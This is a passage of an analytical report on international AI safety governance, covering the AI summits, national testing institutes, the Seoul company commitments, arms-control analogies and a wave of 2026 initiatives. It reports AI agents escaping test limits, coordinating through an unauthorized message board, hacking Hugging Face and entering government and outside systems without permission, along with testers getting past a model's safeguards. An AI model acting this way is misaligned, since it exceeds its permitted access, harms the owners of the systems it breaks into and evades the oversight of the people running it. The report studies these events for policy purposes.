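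The safety report and the institutes continued their work although they were not mentioned in New Delhi, so the table is mainly evidence of whether the duty stays in the governing text. It is weaker evidence of how much time decision-makers spend on a danger, since leaders may privately discuss one that they will not put in a joint declaration.

### Why frontier risk left the text

The timing of the decline fits well with the explanation that hosts control the agenda. Britain hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, and both produced detailed passages on frontier risk. Coverage of frontier risk fell most sharply in Paris, at the first summit that Britain did not help to run. France had chosen broader themes for it, and India then chose its own. A summit host inherits very little, whereas a new chair at the International Labour Organization or the IAEA inherits a constitution, staff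 and a half-finished programme.

But a host cannot make other governments sign, and some declined to in Paris. The host's control also does not explain why the others signed. Any of the 22 Bletchley countries that signed in Paris could have made its signature conditional on a stronger passage on frontier risk. The published texts do not show whether any of them asked for one and were refused, or whether none asked.

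The lack of a permanent secretariat made the subject easier to drop. The ministers at Seoul wanted proposals on thresholds within nine months, but the summit series had no official responsible for collecting them and putting them on the French agenda. The Paris statement lists several upcoming events where governments could follow up on their promises, but not the next summit in the series.

A secretariat would have kept a record of the unfinished work but could not have made governments care about it. WHO has a large permanent staff, and its member states still took four years to agree to the emergency fund that reviewers had recommended.

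The wider membership is a more popular but weaker explanation. On this view, the newer members resemble the majority in the dam agency, who wanted help more than inspection. Most of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi do not develop frontier models, and many have more pressing needs than protection from them. They may want cheap computing power, or models that work in their own languages.

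However, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and India itself supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The ministers' statement at Seoul, backed by 27 countries, was more detailed on severe harm than the leaders' declaration, backed by ten. Poorer countries would also suffer if a model helped to spread a new disease, and they were evidently willing to sign strong language on frontier risk when asked.

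A host that wants as many endorsements as possible may also have to remove whatever any important government dislikes. Nobody votes on a declaration, so if a small country objects, the host can leave it off the list. The United States or China has more leverage, because its absence would dominate the news coverage.

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 probably affected the New Delhi summit more than the Paris one. France had settled the Paris summit's themes before the US election. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that by 4 February, 15 days after Trump took office, EU officials were arranging to endorse the Paris statement. The new administration refused to sign the finished statement.

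The New Delhi declaration seems designed to get American support. Besides frontier risk, it leaves out human rights, privacy and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, all of which were in the Bletchley Declaration. If India had simply replaced safety with development, it would have had good reason to keep the goals, which developing countries value. But the Trump administration had told the UN General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected them. The declaration's repeated promise that everything was voluntary would also have reassured Washington.

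This is an inference from the wording, and other governments may have wanted some of the same cuts. China and Russia often resist language on human rights, and India may have preferred a text that respected "national sovereignty", a phrase the declaration contains. Still, a host seeking signatures may follow the most powerful government, much as the staff in Liu's study did.

Competition for investment gave the hosts a motive to shift the agenda away from frontier risk. At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. A year later, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Some of this money may never arrive, and some might have come without a summit. But a minister can announce pledges on the closing day, and they are the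 kind of easily measured success that politicians would favour under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

A host that courts companies has less reason to spend time on thresholds that its most important guests may dislike. It can still discuss danger with them. Ten companies joined the testing session at Bletchley, and several of their leaders had publicly warned about the risks of AI.

Critics of the New Delhi summit objected to this closeness to business and said the organizers had excluded civil society. These complaints are separate from the one about frontier risk. A trade unionist or privacy campaigner might welcome an agenda that covers jobs and surveillance, then find that companies had far better access to ministers than the people affected. Adding subjects and countries does not by itself make a summit more open. The New Delhi text also dropped some of the subjects such groups care about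 most.

Some governments may have stopped raising frontier risk for a more innocent reason, believing that the institutes and the scientific report now covered it. That would have been a reasonable division of labour. But the New Delhi declaration takes note of a long list of voluntary projects, and it could have included a sentence about the safety report.

No single cause explains the outcomes of both summits. In Paris, the host had other priorities, and no standing body could hold it to earlier promises. In New Delhi, the wish for near-universal endorsement probably mattered more. How much each factor mattered is a matter of judgment, because there have been only four summits and several things changed at once between them.

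### Plans for Geneva

The fifth summit will meet at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The organizers have deliberately left this framework open enough to take account of new developments.

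The plans thus include the word "safe" again, but they apply it to the use of AI, and trust is a much broader idea than frontier risk. A hospital can consider whether to trust a diagnostic tool without anyone asking whether the model behind it could help design a pathogen.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as the summit's delegate. She will coordinate preparations and help shape the agenda. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It has ruled out any influence by sponsors on the agenda or the political results, which may answer part of the criticism of New Delhi. A series of earlier events, the "Road to Geneva", is meant to let researchers and civil society contribute.

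Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is leading preparations for the 2027 summit, has shown limited interest in new international rules. In July 2026 he said that global governance of AI was positive if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). That same week, he spoke for about 40 countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants to stress the participation of developing countries in 2027. In September, Rösti said the summit's main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*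 (2026).

Swiss members of parliament have pushed in the other direction. In October, members from every parliamentary group called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. A motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signers went further, asking the government to use the Geneva summit to begin work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government opposes the motion, although it partly shares its concern.

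The government does support a separate motion from all the parliamentary groups, which asks for more ambition and matching funding. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who helped to bring the motion, says in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the government hesitated at first but has since become more ambitious. Andrey wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, comparable to those for nuclear energy and major banks, and independent testing of models that companies now mostly check themselves. Andrey campaigned for the motion, so has an interest in presenting it as a success. Supporting more ambition in general also commits the government to much less than de Ventura's proposal would.

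As of late November 2026, the published plans contained no draft declaration. When one appears, readers can easily check whether it names a severe harm, sets a date for any work on it and makes somebody responsible. Assigning responsibility may matter most, because the host will change again in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates will hold the summit (Swissinfo, 2026).

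## The safety work begun at the first AI summits

The AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul led to a scientific report, national testing institutes and company promises, none of which later hosts controlled. A later host could leave frontier risk out of its summit declaration, but it could not close another country's institute or cancel a report that another government had commissioned. The report, the institutes and the promises all still existed in late 2026, though some were in much better condition than others.

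### A report with a narrower subject

At Bletchley Park, governments backed a scientific review of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The first full edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. The second (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) followed in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

While the summits were taking on more subjects, the report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which its first edition had covered. After a consultation, the writers limited the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cited the Bletchley Declaration's warning about the frontier and wanted to avoid repeating the work of a new UN scientific panel. Jobs and human autonomy still take up nearly a quarter of the chapter on risks.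 The rest covers misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and malfunctions, including loss of control.

More than 30 people wrote the report under Bengio, who has final responsibility for it. A panel nominated by governments and international organizations comments on drafts but cannot veto anything. This gives Bengio's team unusual freedom compared with the UN climate panel, whose report summaries governments approve line by line. Governments probably accept this freedom more easily because the team makes no policy recommendations.

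The report lists 29 countries with nominees on the panel. They include Mexico, New Zealand and every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except the United States, which had taken part in the first edition. Its absence probably did little harm to the science, because many of the writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers. But the government with the most influence over frontier developers no longer has an official stake in the findings.

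In one of the forewords, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" as AI systems grow more capable. The Indian government was evidently willing to support work on frontier risk even though it had left the subject out of the summit's declaration.

No one appears to have publicly committed to a third edition. The secretariat that supported the second had nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Britain could withdraw its share without asking any other government. Mila notes that Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the UN (2026) expects that panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. A finance ministry looking for savings might decide that one report is enough, although the UN panel covers a much broader subject.

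### Britain's institute under a new name

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as a permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to test models. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute.

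The UK government also changed some of the institute's work. In a letter, a minister told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticized the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI, which carry their own dangers. Critics can reasonably ask whether an institute with close military partners would be frank about those dangers.

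But the institute kept its work on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 it and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The criminal misuse team may distract from this work more than the new name does. Fraud happens every day and the Home Office can count it, so the model of competing tasks would predict that some effort shifts away from rarer dangers.

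More money has probably reduced that pull. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allotted the AI Security Institute £240 million in 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million. According to its website, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

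The institute still answers to the same minister as people who promote AI. It is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, and the October 2026 package that increased its funding also added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is a separate project, but gifts this large give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models the institute tests.

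Parliament has given the institute no power to demand access to those models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI but had not yet done so. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That doesn't solve the institute's problem, because the institute tests models before anyone uses them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

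The gap had practical consequences in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

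The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's money and staff were no help to it in the meantime, since in September it needed the goodwill of the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but point out that it depends on the goodwill of the laboratories.

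The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a developer's permission. In a study described on its website, the institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, carried out cyberattacks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. These results are valuable because nobody can recall an open model after its release, but the government cannot learn from them about a more dangerous model that a company has not yet published.

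The institute also publishes conclusions that developers may not like. In late November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports this warning and a similar one from the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute has not yet shown that it would publish findings that embarrass its own ministers.

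### The American centre's second duty

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change went further than the British renaming because the department also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This gave the centre something close to a promotional mandate, although it kept the job of testing AI models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

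The centre had no statute of its own, so the Commerce Department could change its duties by announcement. Its budget was also much smaller than its British counterpart's. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024.

The centre kept testing after the change. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. The finding was useful for safety, and it also suited a government that wanted customers to buy American. The centre examined American products too. OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company fixed them within one business day. OpenAI's account is unusually direct evidence that a government tester changed what a company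 did.

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to intervene before AI models were released. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had already asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. These interventions were larger than anything the centre had attempted under its old name.

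They suggest that testing survived because the government came to see advanced models as a threat to national security. But the September request about the British institute came from the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. If security officials now decide who sees a model and when, testing could continue while the centre became less important. The tests could also become harder for outsiders to follow, because security officials have less reason than a standards agency to publish their methods.

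### Ten institutes and a shared method

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. In its founding mission statement, the network described its members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

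British and American testers had already jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. On the British team's apprentice-level cyber tasks, the model succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier model. In most cases, the American team got past the safeguards and obtained answers that the model should have refused to give.

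The wider network used its early exercises mainly to compare methods. In one, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and language models judge the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the automated judges. A government that relied on English tests could therefore overestimate how safe a model was for its own citizens. A later exercise covered fraud, leaks of private information and hacking by AI agents, but it was too early to use the scores to compare models reliably.

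In December 2025 the network's members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as the network's coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the New Delhi summit, lists the network's aims as building trust and supporting "confident adoption".

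Those aims sound more promotional than the 2024 mission statement, but the membership and much of the technical work have stayed the same. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, make results comparable and keep records. The network plans to work on agents next. Evaluators could use the guidance to test whether a model can help make a weapon, but it applies equally to testing whether a model is good at customer service, so each institute has to choose which dangers to look for.

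Many governments have found it easier to create AI safety bodies than to equip them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. ICAO's audits show a similar pattern in aviation, where states score better on setting up a safety system than on using it to fix problems.

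### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Samsung and Naver from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable without further precautions. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

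The deadline had an effect, as several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. Most of the signatories kept this promise at least roughly on time. In March 2025, the research organization METR counted 12 companies with such policies, including ten of the original 16 signatories, though xAI had published only a draft.

Publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work on a profitable model. The French non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and scored them between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. The grades measure what companies wrote, so a careful company could score poorly because its document is thin. But a vague threshold is still a problem, because nobody outside the company can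 tell when a model has crossed it.

The companies also interpret and revise their own promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that stops alone may lose customers without making the world safer, but competition was one of the reasons to make a joint promise. The month before, Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before publishing a report on its safety. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and there was no independent body to settle the dispute.

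In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report. It is unclear how much the Seoul commitments contributed to this, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, before the summit. The commitments probably made more difference to companies that had no framework. The number of companies with one more than doubled in 2025, but a November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report described the frameworks' effectiveness in practice as uncertain.

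In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps, including the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of a power to stop dangerous work. By then a few governments had begun turning the practice into law. California passed an act in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. Such laws could keep the frameworks in place even if the Seoul summit were forgotten.

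The companies that made commitments in New Delhi agreed to share anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and settings. Governments could use the data to study jobs and skills. Better multilingual tests could also improve safety, given what the network found about safeguards in different languages. But the companies did not promise in New Delhi to set a danger threshold or to hold back a model. The New Delhi commitments do not cancel or continue those made in Seoul, and a company can meet all the New Delhi commitments without changing its policy on severe risks.

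### Who keeps the work going

The five signs of survival give different results for each part of this work.

| Sign | Safety Report | British institute | American centre | Network | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in the text | Yes, and narrower since 2026 | Yes, but not in statute | Yes, with a promotional duty beside it | Method kept, "safety" gone from the name | Yes, but companies revise their own frameworks |
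| Reserved money and staff | Staff from two institutes | Yes, and growing | Small budget when founded | Relies on its members | Each company decides |
| Independence | Strong | Can publish but cannot demand access | Weak, under the Commerce Department | Depends on each member | Weak, since companies judge themselves |
| Decision-makers' time | Ministers support it, summit texts ignore it | Considerable | Considerable for testing, but led by the White House | Little | Little at later summits, more in parliaments |
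| Change in behaviour | Hard to trace | Found flaws before release | At least one documented fix | Shared testing methods | More frameworks, less proof of restraint |

The British institute does best because it has its own experts and a large budget, but ministers supplied both and could take them away. National governments' interest therefore explains more than organizational strength does. The American case also supports this. The centre was renamed and given a promotional duty, yet its testing grew once the White House began to worry about hacking. This fits Liu's study of job postings, which suggests that an organization's work tends to follow the concerns of its most powerful member.

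Britain plays an unusually large part in this work. It pays for the best-funded institute, coordinates the network, commissioned the Safety Report and provides most of the report's secretariat. If a future chancellor lost interest, all of these could suffer in the same year. Other members could take over some of the work, and Canada already hosts part of the secretariat, but none of them is obliged to. IAEA members, by contrast, owe the money that funds its inspectors, though some pay late.

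These institutions are young, but they have already faced some tests. The British institute has lasted through three prime ministers and a change of ruling party, and the American one through a change of president. So far, though, both governments have been worried about AI and willing to spend on it. WHO's outbreak staff also looked secure after SARS, but lost most of their strength in a budget cut eight years later.

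No developer is known to have abandoned a finished model because an institute objected. If the British institute concluded that a new American model was too dangerous to release, and the developer and the White House disagreed, the institute could give its advice and perhaps publish it, but it could not stop the release. The company could also refuse to show the institute its next model.

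## Moving a risk to a separate body or forum

By September 2026, the AI summits' declarations no longer mentioned frontier risk by name, and the national institutes still working on it could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. Governments that wanted to do more about the risk began working in other forums, a practice known as forum shifting.

States that care about an issue may move it to a new forum because the old one has broadened until the issue gets little time, or has stalled because one government objects. A less admirable reason is to get around opposition from other states. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved much of the negotiation on patents and copyright from a UN agency, where developing countries could block them, to trade talks, where rich countries had more leverage. The founders of a new forum choose its members and write its rules,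 so it usually suits them, but it may still lack the money, inspectors or members needed to control the risk.

### Nuclear suppliers without their customers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The IAEA was a poor place to agree on a response because many of its members wanted easier access to nuclear technology and India sat on its Board. A committee of suppliers already existed under the NPT, but France had not joined that treaty. Seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, therefore began meeting privately in London in 1975. They published common rules for nuclear exports in 1978 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

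The suppliers could agree quickly because there were few of them, and their rules mattered because they made the equipment other countries wanted to buy. The group then lapsed for more than a decade, but revived after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned how much Iraq had bought abroad for its weapons programme. In 1992 the suppliers extended their controls to equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. They also agreed to refuse most nuclear sales to countries that did not accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material.

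The group now has 48 members, no inspectors and no permanent secretariat, and it decides by consensus. It has kept to its original subject for half a century, but it has bent its rules for a powerful member. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, it exempted India from the inspection rule, even though the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test. Countries outside the group have long complained that it withholds technology the NPT promised them.

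### Chemical weapons after the stockpiles

Diplomats originally negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because many governments thought they were less useful in war and easier to give up. The split led to a biological weapons treaty in 1972, which had no inspectors, and a chemical weapons treaty 20 years later, which created an inspectorate.

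The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the convention with about 500 staff and a budget of more than €70 million a year, mostly from assessed contributions. For 26 years, its most visible job was to watch members destroy the weapons they had declared. Eight countries had declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023.

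Much of the OPCW's job was still unfinished, though a finance ministry might reasonably have asked whether it was done. Factories that make pesticides or plastics can also make the ingredients of weapons, and OPCW inspectors visit such plants about 240 times in a normal year. Inspectors also still oversee the destruction of munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. OPCW laboratories have found a riot-control agent, which the treaty bans in warfare, in samples from the front in Ukraine.

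Syria has taken up even more of the organization's time. It joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its account. In 2018 members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look for what remained, possibly at more than 100 sites.

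The treaty also promises cooperation in peaceful chemistry, and the OPCW trains chemists from poorer countries. This programme has stayed much smaller than inspection, which the treaty describes in great detail. Ordinary chemical companies also have a reason to support the treaty, because its members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members.

The OPCW's success is still far from complete. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none ever has. In 2017 Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under OPCW supervision. Just over five months later, in March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors had overseen the destruction of the declared stocks but could not rule out undeclared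 ones, as with Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is as narrow as the chemical treaty and has nearly as many members, but it has no inspectors, only a support office of about four people. The Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history.

Governments spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. The first objection is serious because a biological weapons programme is much easier to hide than a chemical arsenal. It can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and then destroy the evidence quickly.

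The other long dispute is over peaceful cooperation. The treaty promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge. Many developing countries want a body to carry out this promise, and some, including Iran, object to the export controls that Western countries coordinate among themselves. Western governments worry about spreading dangerous skills to countries nobody can inspect. Since members decide by consensus, either side can hold up what the other wants.

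In December 2022 members set up a working group to deal with both disputes, preferably by the end of 2025. Two years later they discussed creating two modest bodies, one to support cooperation and one to advise on new science, but could not reach consensus. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Such a system might find suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but someone would still have to visit the suspected laboratory. The treaty still had no inspectorate in 2026, and its next review conference is due by 2027.

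A separate treaty has therefore kept the biological weapons ban in the governing text but done little for the other signs of survival. The OPCW does better because it has inspectors, mandatory contributions from members, and a voting rule that let it investigate Syria despite Russia's objections.

### What brought frontier risk back

Company executives and scientists had warned about frontier AI since before the Bletchley Park summit, but governments still left the subject out of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a UN scientific panel's account that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also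 entered a government database of health statistics.

Other companies had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without permission in four cases, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own.

Several chief executives called for slower development in September. At about the same time, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned finance ministers that many institutions now depended on the same few models, so one weakness could spread quickly.

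The incidents probably mattered more than the warnings. Governments had heard warnings for three years, and the executives' September appeals may have been a reaction to the incidents. The documents that followed also describe the incidents quite closely. A joint call by Finland, Norway and other governments mentions AI systems bypassing test safeguards and entering real systems without permission, and an accord between the White House and AI companies has a clause on models that hack.

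None of these incidents involved a biological weapon, although many of the new texts mention such weapons. They were near misses and may hold ministers' attention only briefly. Governments gave WHO money and new rules after SARS, then let its outbreak staff shrink.

### Six initiatives in nine weeks

Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, governments, companies and the UN produced six initiatives on the safety of advanced AI.

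| Initiative | Who joined | Notable absences | Main promises or requests | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission; 32 countries by 20 November | At first, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India | Mandatory testing before release; shared incident reports | A possible new institution |
| UN Security Council meeting, 23 September | Council members and four invited speakers | None of the powers with a veto | Statements only | None |
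| Singapore's proposal, 26 September | Singapore; Türkiye made a similar appeal | No text to sign yet | A framework convention on AI safeguards | A possible new institution |
| White House accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign companies | Four layers of controls and audits | Company auditors and board committees |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies by 10 November; more later | On the 10 November list, the United States, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Common testing, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | An existing network of testers |
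| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | The UN, Barbados and about 150 expected participants | No list of signatories | A risk framework within a year; more computing power for poorer countries | A proposed fund |

The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to let independent evaluators test models before release, with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

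Half of the first 20 countries to sign, including Norway and Finland themselves, had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the return of frontier risk had support beyond the governments that had raised it in 2023. But *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that several of the biggest AI powers were missing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked because the suppliers were members. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so the September coalition resembles a group of worried customers more than one of suppliers.

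### The Security Council and Singapore's proposal

The UN Security Council includes all the major powers, and its decisions can bind every UN member. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting France called on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

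Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the invited speakers made quite specific proposals. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did, but he warned against science-fiction imagery and called for more open-source AI.

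Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its members from developing such weapons by any means, so a new ban would add little without a way to check compliance, which Amodei also proposed.

The permanent members disagreed on what should follow. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques that force countries to take sides. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. Russia's representative said that each country should decide on its own controls,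 according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. Britain promised to make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027.

The meeting was only a briefing, and the United States could have vetoed any binding decision. Ministers at the Council gave frontier risk an hour of attention, which it had not received in the New Delhi declaration, but the meeting assigned no one a task. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Because these two countries host most frontier developers, such a deal could matter more than a declaration by 30 others, if they use it when an incident occurs.

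Three days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked governments to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and members negotiate the harder obligations later. This method can work quickly, as it did when governments signed a general treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 and, two years later, a protocol limiting the chemicals that damaged it. The method can also be very slow, as it has been under the 1992 climate convention.

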